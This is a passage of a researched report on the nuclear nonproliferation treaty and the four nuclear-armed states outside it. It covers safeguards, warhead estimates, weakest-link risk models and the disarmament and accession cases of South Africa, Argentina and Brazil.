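# Nuclear holdout states and how the nonproliferation regime managed without them

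## The nonproliferation treaty and the four states outside it

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the main international agreement limiting how many states have nuclear weapons. It opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force in March 1970, and its members made it permanent in 1995. Almost every state belongs, and the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* lists 191 parties.

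Four states with nuclear weapons are outside the nonproliferation treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. North Korea joined in 1985 and announced its withdrawal in 2003. Governments still dispute whether that withdrawal was lawful, so the count of 191 parties includes North Korea. In this report, "holdout" means a state that has the relevant capability and never joined, which describes the first three. "Outsider" covers all four, since the treaty does not bind North Korea in practice either.

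Over the years, governments have supplemented the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) with inspections, groups of exporting states, Security Council resolutions, national laws and bilateral deals. Together with the NPT, these make up the nonproliferation regime. The regime's rules do not bind every state able to cause the harm it is meant to prevent.

### The bargain, article by article

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* divides its members into two classes with different duties. Article IX of the text published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China meet that test. Every other state counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has built nuclear weapons since.

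Article I bars the five nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and from helping any non-nuclear-weapon state make or acquire them. Under Article II, all other members agree not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, and not to seek or accept help in making them.

Article III requires each non-nuclear-weapon member to conclude an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) so that inspectors can verify that the state is not diverting nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. The article's second paragraph bars all members from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially made for processing or producing it, to any non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material comes under inspection.

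In exchange, Article IV recognises the right of all parties to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Parties that can share equipment, materials and information commit to doing so. Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. The article has no deadline, and members still argue about its force. The NPT Preparatory Committee's *Chair's summary* (2024) records that many members rely on a 1996 advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice, in which the judges found a duty to conclude disarmament negotiations as well as hold them. One state told the same meeting that its nuclear modernisation programme was fully compatible with its commitments.

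Very little of this applies to a state that has not joined. A holdout has made no promise under Article II, owes no inspections under Article III, has no duty to negotiate under Article VI and has no claim on the cooperation in Article IV. The treaty affects it only through its suppliers, whom Articles I and III restrain, and for that purpose India, Pakistan and Israel count as non-nuclear-weapon states even though all three have the weapons. Perkovich (2004) wrote in *Strengthening non-proliferation rules and norms* that the three, having never signed, keep a sovereign "right" to possess nuclear weapons. By the same logic, a holdout does not breach the NPT by helping another country towards a bomb.

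### Why joining means disarming

In 1968, the five states that met the treaty's cut-off date were the only ones that had tested nuclear weapons. The date has not changed since, but India exploded its first device in 1974, Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons and has never announced a test. Under the treaty, all four are therefore non-nuclear-weapon states. If India joined, Article II would prohibit its existing arsenal, and Article III would require it to open all its peaceful nuclear activities to inspection.

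France abstained when the UN General Assembly voted on the treaty in June 1968, according to the voting record the IAEA printed, and it stayed outside the treaty until 1992. It could still join as a nuclear-weapon state and keep its arsenal because it had tested in 1960, before the treaty's cutoff date.

Members could in principle change which states count as nuclear-weapon states by amending the treaty under Article VIII. A majority of all parties, currently at least 96, must approve an amendment. That majority must include all five nuclear-weapon states and every party then on the IAEA's Board of Governors, so any one of these states can block it. The amendment takes effect only after a majority of the same composition has ratified it, and only for the states that have ratified.

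Treaty members have shown little sign of wanting to give the states outside it a separate status. They hold a review conference roughly every five years, and in the action plan agreed at the NPT Review Conference (2010) they called on those states to accede as non-nuclear-weapon states "promptly and without any conditions". That is still the most recent agreed text on the subject, because the 2026 conference was the third in a row to end without a final document, as the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) notes in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). American policy has been similar. Miller and Scheinman, in *Israel, India, and Pakistan*, quote John Wolf, an assistant secretary of state under George W. Bush, telling treaty members that the United States did not support any change that would give the outsiders a separate status.

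This firmness is understandable, because more than 180 states gave up the option of a bomb when they joined, and a special category for latecomers would let a few states have both membership and the bomb. But it leaves the holdouts with no reason to accept the terms they are offered. In October 2017 India's representative told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that the question of joining as a non-nuclear-weapon state "does not arise". Tasleem's *Non-NPT Nuclear-Armed States and the NPT* cites this statement alongside similar positions in Pakistan and Israel.

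### What inspectors can and cannot see

"Safeguards" are the accounting, monitoring and inspections the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The kind of agreement a state has signed determines how much of its nuclear programme inspectors may examine.

Ordinary NPT members accept comprehensive safeguards, also called full-scope safeguards. Liou explains in *Legally bound* that the state must declare all the nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, and the IAEA must ensure that safeguards cover all of it. Finland brought the first such agreement into force in 1972. The weak point is the declaration, as Iraq showed by running a secret weapons programme while its comprehensive agreement was in force. The IAEA later acknowledged that its system had until then concentrated on the material and activities that states declared.

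The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors short-notice access to any building on a nuclear site, lets them take environmental samples, and extends their oversight to research that involves no nuclear material. States choose whether to sign one, and the agency can conclude less about those that don't. For 31 states that had a comprehensive agreement but no protocol in 2024, it could find only that the material they had declared remained in peaceful activities, and could not rule out that they had undeclared material.

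India, Pakistan and Israel have item-specific safeguards, an older type that covers only the material, facilities and equipment named in each agreement. The IAEA's *Safeguards agreements* describes their purpose as ensuring that the named items do not contribute to any nuclear weapon or other military use. Inspectors have no right to enter facilities the agreements leave out, including the reactors and processing plants that feed the three weapons programmes. The Hindu reported at the time that the 2010 review conference referred to the holdouts as three states "operating unsafeguarded nuclear facilities".

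Israel's research centre near Dimona, in the Negev desert, is one of these facilities. Construction at a new site there intensified in 2025. Israel has not disclosed the purpose, but Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, think Israel may be building a new reactor to produce plutonium. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, Israel would have to declare such a reactor and let inspectors in. In 1988, the IAEA's member states already wanted Israel to put all its nuclear facilities under safeguards (*Background document prepared by the International Atomic Energy Agency*, 2025), and the agency's director general is still pressing for comprehensive safeguards across the whole region.

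A holdout can also sign an Additional Protocol, but on easier terms. States with comprehensive agreements must adopt the whole model text, while those with item-specific agreements may adopt only the measures they are "prepared to accept", in the IAEA's words. Of the three, India has a protocol in force, according to the Arms Control Association, a research group in Washington.

The five nuclear-weapon states also choose which facilities to offer for inspection, and the agency may select some from each state's list. In this respect the holdouts are more like the five than like ordinary members, because inspectors see part of the civil programme and none of the weapons work. North Korea, however, has admitted no inspectors since 2009.

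### Why each of the four is outside

India abstained in the 1968 vote. It has said ever since that the treaty is discriminatory, because it lets five states keep a weapon it forbids to all others and separates the two groups only by a date. India also had a strategic reason. China, one of the five, had defeated it in a border war in 1962 and tested its first bomb in 1964. The Council on Foreign Relations' archived backgrounder *The Four Nuclear Outlier States* lists fear of China's military strength among the main motives for India's nuclear programme, along with the conflict with Pakistan and a wish for greater standing in the world.

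The principle and the security motive led India to the same policy, so it is difficult to say how much the principle mattered by itself. India's response to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty gives a partial test. The treaty would forbid nuclear explosions by every state, and Miller and Scheinman class it as non-discriminatory for that reason. India has not signed it either, though it has observed a voluntary moratorium on testing since its 1998 tests. Indian diplomats made a serious argument in 1996 that a test ban with no timetable for disarmament would favour the states that had already finished testing. Even so, India seems unlikely to have joined an NPT with equal rules while China kept its bombs.

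Pakistan's position follows from India's. It voted for the treaty in 1968 but did not sign it. Miller and Scheinman write that Pakistan pursued nuclear weapons because it believed it needed to match India and to make up for weaker conventional forces in a possible war over Kashmir. Pakistan's accession therefore depends on what India decides. Tasleem judges that Pakistan would concede no more than India does to join the main group of nuclear exporters. Pakistani officials also tie nuclear disarmament to limits on conventional arms, where India has the advantage.

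Israel, which also voted for the treaty, says it stays out for its security. It accepts in principle a Middle East free of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but only after a durable peace and with thorough verification of every state in the region, including Iran. Its governments also doubt that the treaty would protect them. When the 2010 conference singled Israel out by name, its government replied that the real problem was countries that had signed the NPT and then "brazenly violated it", and listed Iraq, Libya, Syria and Iran (World Nuclear News, *NPT review concludes in New York*). Iraq's hidden programme gives that argument some force. Miller and Scheinman object to waiting for peace first. They argue that Israel's arsenal is itself one of Iran's incentives to acquire a bomb, so restraint that comes only after peace may be too late.

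North Korea's legal position differs from that of the holdouts, which never joined the treaty. North Korea joined in 1985, later refused inspections at its Yongbyon nuclear site, and was already in breach of its obligations when it announced that it was leaving. It conducted its first nuclear test three years after the announcement.

The NPT is open to the 193 members of the United Nations and to the Holy See and Palestine, which have both joined. It has 191 parties, which leaves four states outside: India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan. South Sudan became independent in 2011 and has no nuclear programme, so its absence leaves no arsenal uncovered. Equatorial Guinea, Guinea and Somalia are parties but have yet to bring their required safeguards agreements into force. These gaps matter less than the absence of states that can build nuclear weapons.

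### How many weapons the outsiders have

None of the four publishes a count of its warheads. The most widely used estimates are SIPRI's, and the table below gives Kristensen and Korda's figures for January 2026.

| State | Relation to the NPT | Estimated warheads | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Never joined | 190 | 1.6% |
| Pakistan | Never joined | 170 | 1.4% |
| Israel | Never joined | 90 | 0.7% |
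| North Korea | Joined 1985, announced withdrawal 2003 | 60 | 0.5% |
| All four outsiders | | 510 | 4.2% |
| Five nuclear-weapon states | Members | 11,677 | 95.8% |
| World | | 12,187 | 100% |

Such estimates rest mainly on two kinds of evidence. Analysts work out how much plutonium and highly enriched uranium a state has probably produced, and use the amount each warhead needs to calculate the most warheads it could have built. They then look at the missiles, aircraft and submarines that could carry the weapons to judge how many it has assembled. The two results differ considerably for North Korea, which probably has material for at least 90 warheads and has assembled about 60.

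The margins of error are wide, and widest for Israel. According to a Council on Foreign Relations backgrounder, one respected estimate around 2010 put the Israeli arsenal at 75 to 200 warheads. The backgrounder gave India 60 to 80 warheads and Pakistan 70 to 90, and credited North Korea with material for about 12 bombs. The direction of change is clearer than the exact numbers. In roughly fifteen years, the Indian, Pakistani and North Korean programmes have all grown severalfold or close to it, while the world total has fallen because Russia and the United States are dismantling old weapons.

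The total of 12,187 includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement, nearly all of them Russian or American, which slightly lowers the share held by the four states outside the treaty. Those four states hold 5.2 per cent of the 9,745 warheads in military stockpiles, which is still a small share. However, they make up 44 per cent of the world's nine nuclear-armed states.

Which of these shares matters more depends on the danger. The American and Russian arsenals account for most of the destruction that a nuclear war could cause. But nearly half of the governments that could start such a war, or pass a weapon design to someone new, are outside the treaty. India and Pakistan have only about 3 per cent of the world's warheads between them, yet in May 2025 India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles. Both governments took care to keep the fighting conventional.

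Members of a regime with such a gap have to judge how dangerous an outsider is and whether any inducement would persuade it to join. If none would, they can restrict its purchases, try to stop it from arming others, and penalize it when it tests a weapon. If it keeps its weapons anyway, they must decide whether to tolerate the arsenal quietly or to bargain with the outsider and trade on special terms. They also need a way to tell whether any of these measures worked, and a response to any member that leaves.

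## Estimating the danger from one outsider: the weakest-link argument

A treaty with gaps can look useless. If India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea could start a nuclear war tomorrow, the promises of more than 180 other states seem to make little difference. The reasoning has four steps:

1. A nuclear catastrophe would kill millions of people, and nobody could undo it.
2. Any one state with nuclear weapons can cause it.
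3. The treaty's rules do not bind states outside it.
4. So a regime with even one capable outsider gives no real protection.

The first three statements are broadly true, and together they show that the danger is above zero. The fourth concerns how large the danger is, and it follows only if one outsider is about as dangerous as many, which the first three do not establish. The second statement also applies to the five nuclear-weapon states, which belong to the treaty and hold most of the world's warheads. If one capable state were enough to make the regime worthless, the regime would be worthless even if every state joined.

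### Minimum, sum and maximum

The idea that the least careful participant sets everyone's safety comes from the economics of public goods, which benefit everyone, including those who paid nothing towards them. Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good is the total of what each person contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, set out two other possibilities. If x₁ to xₙ are the separate contributions and X is the amount the community ends up with, the three rules are:

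- Summation: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- Weakest-link: X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)
- Best-shot: X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Cuts in greenhouse gases follow the summation rule, because a tonne saved in any country counts the same. A chain follows the weakest-link rule, because it breaks at its weakest link. A new vaccine is a best-shot good, because one successful laboratory can supply the knowledge to everyone.

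Many real problems lie between the first two rules. *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a short correction by Hirshleifer (1985), gave a formula for them that ranks the contributions from smallest to largest, multiplies each by a weight, and adds the results. This gives the ordinary sum if every weight is 1, and the minimum if the smallest contribution has a weight of 1 and the others have 0.

The table applies these rules to five imaginary countries, each with an effort score from 0 to 10. The last row uses weights of 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and 1⁄16, chosen only for illustration.

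| Rule | Four countries at 9, one at 1 | All five at 9 | Share achieved despite the laggard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | 37 | 45 | 82% |
| Weakest-link | 1 | 9 | 11% |
| Best-shot | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| Falling weights | 9.4 | 17.4 | 54% |

One laggard can wipe out almost all of a group's benefit or do no harm at all, depending on how the members' efforts combine. Calling nonproliferation a weakest-link problem is therefore a strong factual claim that needs evidence.

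Hirshleifer also showed that people undersupply a weakest-link good less than other public goods. A country can't free ride on its neighbours, because if it contributes less than they do, it lowers the result for itself as well. If two countries want different amounts, both will provide the smaller amount. The laboratory experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under best-shot. But the theory assumes that everyone wants some of the good, and a holdout that regards its bomb as protection may want none.

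### Why smallpox fits the model better than the bomb

The economist Scott Barrett applied these categories to problems between states in the opening chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). His clearest weakest-link case is disease eradication, where "failure by just one country to eliminate the disease foils the entire effort".

In *Global Disease Eradication*, Barrett gives the exact condition for eradicating a disease. Let R₀ be the average number of people one patient infects when nobody is immune. The disease dies out in a country once the immunised share of the population reaches 1 − 1/R₀. Polio has an R₀ of about 6, so the threshold is about 83 per cent, and a country can leave some people unvaccinated. But eradication requires every country to reach the threshold, so if p₁ to pₙ are the national vaccination rates, min(p₁, …, pₙ)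 must be at least 1 − 1/R₀.

Smallpox fits the model because rich countries could stop vaccinating only once the disease had disappeared everywhere. They had eliminated it at home long before the last cases elsewhere, but they had to keep vaccinating in case it came back, and would have had to even if only one country still had it. Barrett's chapter puts the benefits of eradication to the world at about $1.35 billion a year, for some $98 million in international aid.

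Clearing smallpox from most countries still saved lives. The disease killed between 1.5 and 2 million people in 1967, and a country that controlled it had fewer deaths whatever its neighbours did. This benefit grew with each country cleared, although the campaign also had a benefit that came only once the last country was cleared.

Nuclear weapons policy has the same two parts. One aim is a world in which no state needs a deterrent, which a single armed holdout can prevent. The other is to have fewer nuclear-armed states and fewer chances of war, and each state that abstains helps with that even if others do not. Article VI of the nonproliferation treaty mentions the first aim, but most of the treaty's operative provisions serve the second.

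Barrett did not class nonproliferation as a weakest-link good either. A table from his book *Why Cooperate?*, reprinted by the research group AI Impacts (2016), puts it under "mutual restraint", along with the non-use of nuclear weapons and bans on testing. The table does list securing nuclear materials under weakest-link. That makes sense, because a thief can pick the worst-guarded store in the world, which may be in a member state.

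The difference affects the remedy. Barrett (2006) warns that a treaty may be the wrong instrument for a weakest-link good, since it binds only the states that choose to join. Aid can work when a state is willing to act but too poor. In *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, Barrett (2007) writes that some countries could not eliminate smallpox without help from others. Even then, the money arrived slowly, and donors gave less than $200,000 a year in cash during the programme's first seven years.

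Holdouts such as India have the capacity to give up their weapons but do not want to. Their incentives also differ from those in smallpox eradication. The last country with smallpox had a strong reason to eliminate it, because it would then share in the savings, whereas the last country with a bomb would have a reason to keep it, because it would have an advantage over everyone else.

### How the danger grows with each armed state

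If each armed state has its own independent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If, purely for illustration, each armed state has a 1 per cent yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, the total yearly chance is 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9 per cent, with four such states and 1 − 0.99²⁵, or 22.2 per cent, with 25. The average wait for a catastrophe would be about 25 years with four armed states and four and a half years with 25. A regime that held the number at four rather than 25 would have removed more than four-fifths of the yearly danger, even though it failed to bring in the outsiders.

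The answer changes if the states differ or if their risks are linked:

| Illustrative assumption | Yearly danger with 4 armed states | Yearly danger with 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Each state has an independent 1% risk | 3.9% | 22.2% |
| One state has a 10% risk, the rest 1% each | 12.7% | 29.3% |
| One shared trigger with a 1% risk sets off all of them | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| One state is certain to cause a catastrophe | 100% | 100% |

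The last row is the true weakest-link case. One factor in the formula is zero, so every other state's restraint makes no difference. In the second row, one state is ten times as dangerous as the others, but keeping 21 more states from arming still cuts the danger by more than half. The weakest-link argument holds only if an outsider is almost sure to cause a disaster, and none of the four has caused one in decades of having the bomb.

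The 1 per cent figure is almost certainly too high. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace*, asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with a strong record in forecasting, how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median expert answered 5 per cent and the median superforecaster 1 per cent. Spread evenly over about 21 years and nine armed states, the experts' figure is roughly 0.03 per cent per state per year. This estimate is very uncertain, since the middle half of the experts' answers ranged from 1 to 18.5 per cent, but the comparison between the two worlds barely depends on it. At the lower rate, the yearly danger is about 0.1 per cent with four states and 0.7 per cent with 25, so the larger group is still about six times as dangerous.

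Independence is a poor assumption for wars, which need at least two sides. A nuclear war between India and Pakistan would be one catastrophe involving two states. If the four states in the example formed two hostile pairs, each with a 1 per cent yearly chance of nuclear war, the total would be 2.0 per cent instead of 3.9. Linking the risks this way lowers the chance of a nuclear war in a given year but raises the number of states involved if one occurs.

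The danger a new nuclear state adds therefore depends heavily on its enemies. If nine states shared the danger equally, a tenth would increase it by about a ninth. Williams and colleagues asked experts how their forecasts would change if Iran acquired nuclear weapons by 2030, and the median estimate of the risk of catastrophe rose by half. Iran would be arming against Israel, which already has the bomb. Some of the increase may reflect what experts would infer about the region if Iran had the bomb, rather than danger the bomb itself would cause, since the question did not separate the two.

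A state that gets the bomb can also lead others to get it. If each new armed state leads r others to arm, on average, then one such state results in 1 + r + r² + … armed states, counting itself. This sum equals 1/(1 − r) when r is below 1, so the total is 1.25 states if r is 0.2, 2 if r is 0.5, and 5 if r is 0.8. If r is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and in this model the chain ends only when no capable states are left.

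Barrett's formula for infections is similar, since a disease dies out once each case causes, on average, fewer than one new case. The formula also suggests how a regime can be useful while outsiders remain. If membership makes an outsider's neighbours less willing or able to follow its example, r falls, and each outsider does less damage than it would without the treaty.

Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better*, argued that nuclear weapons make governments more cautious, so their slow spread could make war less likely. Brito and Intriligator (1996), in *Proliferation and the Probability of War*, pointed out that qualitative claims cannot settle the question. Settling it requires a model that predicts how much each country's chance of starting a nuclear war would change.

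In the example, if a fifth state joined the four, and the resulting caution cut every state's yearly risk from 1 per cent to below about 0.8 per cent, the total danger would fall. Nobody has reliably measured such changes. Waltz's argument is also weaker for accidents and theft, because a government's caution about starting a war does not guarantee good locks or reliable warning systems.

### What would count as evidence of harm

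An outsider can do harm in four ways. It can use its own weapons or lose control of them, supply other states, lead its rivals to imitate it, or by its example cause members to lose faith in the treaty.

The clearest confirmation of the first route would be a nuclear attack or an accidental explosion. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so analysts rely on near misses such as false alarms and crises in which governments prepared their weapons. The median expert surveyed by Williams and colleagues would not raise the forecast of catastrophe after an accidental detonation, but would triple it after a launch by a government that wrongly believed it was under attack.

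The same survey gives a rough idea of the outsiders' share of the danger. Three of the five rivalries it covered involve an outsider: India and Pakistan, the Korean Peninsula, and Israel and Iran. The median expert gave India and Pakistan a 15 per cent chance of being the main cause if a catastrophe occurred, although their arsenals are small. These estimates are opinions, and the panel included very few people from East Asia or the Middle East.

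Much of this danger comes from having an arsenal and would remain if the treaty admitted Pakistan as a nuclear-weapon state. Showing that being outside the treaty adds to the danger would require evidence that outsiders have more false alarms, worse custody of their weapons or riskier crises than the five recognized nuclear-weapon states, after accounting for arsenal size and the enemies each state faces.

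Supplying others leaves better evidence, such as seized cargoes, parts that inspectors can trace to a factory, and weapon designs found with recipients. Investigators have this kind of evidence about the network that the engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan ran from Pakistan. One well-documented case is enough to prove that the route exists, but showing how often outsiders use it requires a longer record.

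It is harder to prove that states build bombs because their rivals have them. China, India and Pakistan first tested theirs in that order, but each government had other motives too, and the order of the tests can't show how much each motive mattered. Records showing that a rival's weapon led a government to build its own would be stronger evidence. Any count also has to include states that never built a bomb despite having a nuclear-armed neighbour.

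### Loss of faith and the case for universal membership

Supporters of universal membership worry most about the fourth route. They argue that holdouts weaken the obligations of every party, including those with no nuclear-armed neighbour. A government that gave up the bomb did so partly because it expected others to do the same. If a few states keep their weapons, escape most inspections and face few consequences, that government will find its own restraint harder to defend at home. Members also find it harder to enforce the rules against each other when an outsider in the same region is exempt. Perkovich holds that the three holdouts' position outside the rules "undermines global security" and that Israel's status causes turmoil in the regime.

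Universalists can also argue that the risk accumulates over time. At the illustrative 1 per cent per state per year, four armed states have about a 70 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within 30 years. On those figures, holding the number down delays the danger without making the world safe. This is a good reason to keep trying to reduce the number of armed states. It doesn't show that the time already gained was worthless, and it applies just as much to the five arsenals inside the treaty.

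The review conferences are the most visible test of members' faith in the treaty, and the last three all ended without an agreed document. Do Hung Viet, the Vietnamese diplomat who presided over the latest one in May, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime" (Arms Control Association, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). Six months later, in *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation*, Khotcholava (2026) still saw divisions over disarmament, nonproliferation and the peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

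Holdouts are only partly responsible for the deadlocks at NPT review conferences. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, a dispute centered on Israel's arsenal. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant. In 2026 the main obstacle was a sentence about Iran, a treaty member, although Iran also wanted the document to condemn American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded facilities. Goodman (2026) notes in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that a single regional issue caused the deadlock each time, and argues that these conferences should not focus on regional issues.

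Failure to agree on a document is also weak evidence that members are losing faith in the treaty itself. At the 2026 conference, they still stated their general support for it. Stronger evidence would include notices of withdrawal, new limits on inspectors, or a weapons-related programme that a government justified by pointing to a holdout. Universalists may answer that such signs would come too late, because a government that had lost faith in the treaty would have good reason to stay in and hide its work, as Iraq did.

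## Persuading outsiders to join: South Africa, Argentina, Brazil and Ukraine

At the start of 1991, China and France were still outside the treaty, South Africa was secretly dismantling six nuclear weapons, and Argentina and Brazil ran enrichment plants closed to international inspectors. By January 2000, the Acronym Institute (2000), a British disarmament group, listed only four states that had not joined: Cuba, India, Israel and Pakistan. Cuba joined in 2002.

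About 50 states joined the NPT during the 1990s, based on the dates in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) States Parties* (2009). Most were newly independent or had no nuclear industry, so their membership changed little. The table lists the accessions that mattered more, with dates from the Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, except Cuba's, which is from the 2009 list.

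| State | Joined | Position beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 10 July 1991 | Had built six nuclear weapons |
| China | 9 March 1992 | Nuclear-weapon state, kept its arsenal |
| France | 3 August 1992 | Nuclear-weapon state, kept its arsenal |
| Belarus | 22 July 1993 | Soviet weapons on its soil |
| Kazakhstan | 14 February 1994 | Soviet weapons on its soil |
| Ukraine | 5 December 1994 | Soviet weapons on its soil |
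| Argentina | 10 February 1995 | Advanced nuclear programme, no weapons |
| Brazil | 18 September 1998 | Advanced nuclear programme, no weapons |
| Cuba | 4 November 2002 | No weapons |

The 2009 list puts Belarus's accession five months earlier, probably because a state may lodge its papers in Washington, London or Moscow.

China and France gave up no warheads when they joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so their accession is little guide to persuading a holdout to disarm. But it meant that Article I's ban on helping other countries acquire nuclear weapons now bound all five nuclear-weapon states.

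### South Africa builds six bombs and dismantles them

South Africa is the only state to have scrapped nuclear weapons that it built itself. Its programme began in 1971 as secret research into explosives for mining. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), the prime minister approved a limited nuclear deterrent in 1974. South Africa had not yet joined the treaty, so building a bomb did not breach it.

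South African engineers completed their first nuclear device in November 1979, a second in 1982 and four more between 1987 and 1989. All six used the simplest design, the "gun" type, which fires one piece of highly enriched uranium into another. Stumpf (1995), who chaired the committee that oversaw the dismantling, put the programme's cost at less than 680 million rand, or about $200 million.

South Africa's government adopted a three-phase strategy for its nuclear weapons in 1978 and never planned to use them on a battlefield. At first, it would neither confirm nor deny that it had a bomb. If Soviet-backed forces threatened its territory, it would tell the United States or another power in confidence, hoping to prompt an intervention. If that failed, it would announce the weapons or test one underground. It never went beyond the first phase.

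F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989, when the threat behind this strategy was disappearing. The parties to the war in Angola had agreed a ceasefire, Cuba had agreed to withdraw 50,000 troops, neighbouring Namibia was about to become independent, and the Soviet bloc was breaking up. In *Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session* (1993), he told parliament that the deterrent had become superfluous and an obstacle to better foreign relations. His own convictions probably mattered too. The FW de Klerk Foundation's *On the 30th anniversary of decision to dismantle nuclear programme* claims that he had never really accepted the strategic case for the weapons.

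In November 1989 de Klerk approved in principle a plan to dismantle the weapons and join the treaty. On 26 February 1990 he gave the written order to dismantle the six devices and an unfinished seventh. Technicians began dismantling the first device that July, still in secret, with a professor of nuclear physics as independent auditor. They melted down the uranium cores and returned the metal from Armscor, the state arms company, to the Atomic Energy Corporation, which had produced it.

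South Africa joined the treaty on 10 July 1991, but the last of the weapons uranium did not leave Armscor until the night of 5 September. The country's comprehensive safeguards agreement, which took effect ten days later, did not require it to explain what its nuclear material had been for.

De Klerk disclosed the programme on 24 March 1993. He presented this as a voluntary act of openness, but he also complained of allegations that South Africa was hiding enriched uranium. A day later, the CIA's *South Africa* (1993) judged that press reports and outside scrutiny had probably forced him to disclose it. He had ordered the programme's documents destroyed the week before his announcement, and officials finished destroying them on 23 March.

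### How inspectors checked the account

The IAEA had to find out whether South Africa had declared all the weapons-grade uranium it had ever made. Its main method was to balance the books of the pilot enrichment plant. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs in concentrated form. An enrichment plant neither creates nor destroys uranium-235, so the amount going in must equal the amount coming out:

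F·x_F = P·x_P + W·x_W + losses

F, P and W are the masses of natural feed, enriched product and depleted waste, and each x is the fraction of uranium-235 in that material. If inspectors know the feed, the waste and the losses, they can calculate the product and compare it with what the state declared.

The waste was the hardest part to account for. Stumpf writes that more than 270 cylinders of depleted uranium contained far more uranium-235 in total than the weapons-grade stock did, and that the operators had never measured them accurately because the material was worth so little. A small percentage error in measuring the waste could therefore cause a large error in the estimate of how much weapons-grade uranium had been made. For illustration, if the cylinders held 1,000 kilograms of uranium-235, a 5 per cent error would leave 50 kilograms unexplained.

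The inspectors' first calculation, in 1992, showed a discrepancy. They narrowed it by reviewing many thousands of operating records, including those for periods when the plant was shut down, and technical reports on chemical losses peculiar to its process. They also calculated how much weapons-grade uranium the plant could have made in the time it ran. Fortunately, many of the plant's records went back to the mid-1970s, the IAEA reported in 1992, although safeguards rules require a state to keep records for only five years. In September 1993 the agency found it "reasonable to conclude" that both calculations matched the declaration.

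Checking the weapons themselves was a smaller job, taking about 30 person-days in the field according to *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (Kelley, 2023), an account by the American weapons engineer who carried out this part of the investigation. Inspectors traced the transfers of weapons-grade uranium between the Atomic Energy Corporation and Armscor, and compared the identification numbers on surviving parts with the logbooks workers kept as they built each device. They also watched contractors fill two test shafts in the Kalahari desert with sand and reinforced concrete.

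Inspectors could not reconstruct the programme's full history. South Africa had no records of how it dismantled its first device, or of the natural and depleted uranium it used in experiments. It had also agreed with the IAEA that inspectors would not ask about foreign suppliers or about the aircraft and missiles that might have carried the weapons. Kelley thinks these restrictions were reasonable and did not prevent a resolution, but his first lesson for future cases is to preserve evidence until inspectors have analysed it. The agency did not formally conclude that all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use until 2010.

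South Africa was also an unusually easy case because it had six simple weapons, one plant had made the uranium for them, and the government wanted inspectors to believe it. The same accounting would leave a much larger margin of error for India or Pakistan, which have far larger arsenals and decades of production to account for.

### Argentina and Brazil inspect each other first

Argentina and Brazil shared India's view that the treaty was discriminatory, but they reached the same level of inspection by another route. Civilian governments replaced military rule in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985. In the years that followed, experts from both countries met regularly to exchange information and design a system of mutual inspection. An article in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International argues that these experts helped turn the nuclear rivalry into cooperation.

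Presidents Carlos Menem and Fernando Collor adopted the scheme. In November 1990 they set up a common system of accounting for nuclear material and began reciprocal inspections. In July 1991 the two countries renounced nuclear explosives of any kind and created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials, known as ABACC, to run the system. The agency, based in Rio de Janeiro, appoints the inspectors, carries out inspections and evaluates the results.

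In December 1991 Argentina, Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA signed the Quadripartite Agreement, which placed both countries under comprehensive safeguards and international inspection. Brazil's congress took two years to approve it, and it came into force in March 1994. A speaker quoted in the Institute for Science and International Security's *ABACC* thought the delay was useful because it gave the new agency time to prepare.

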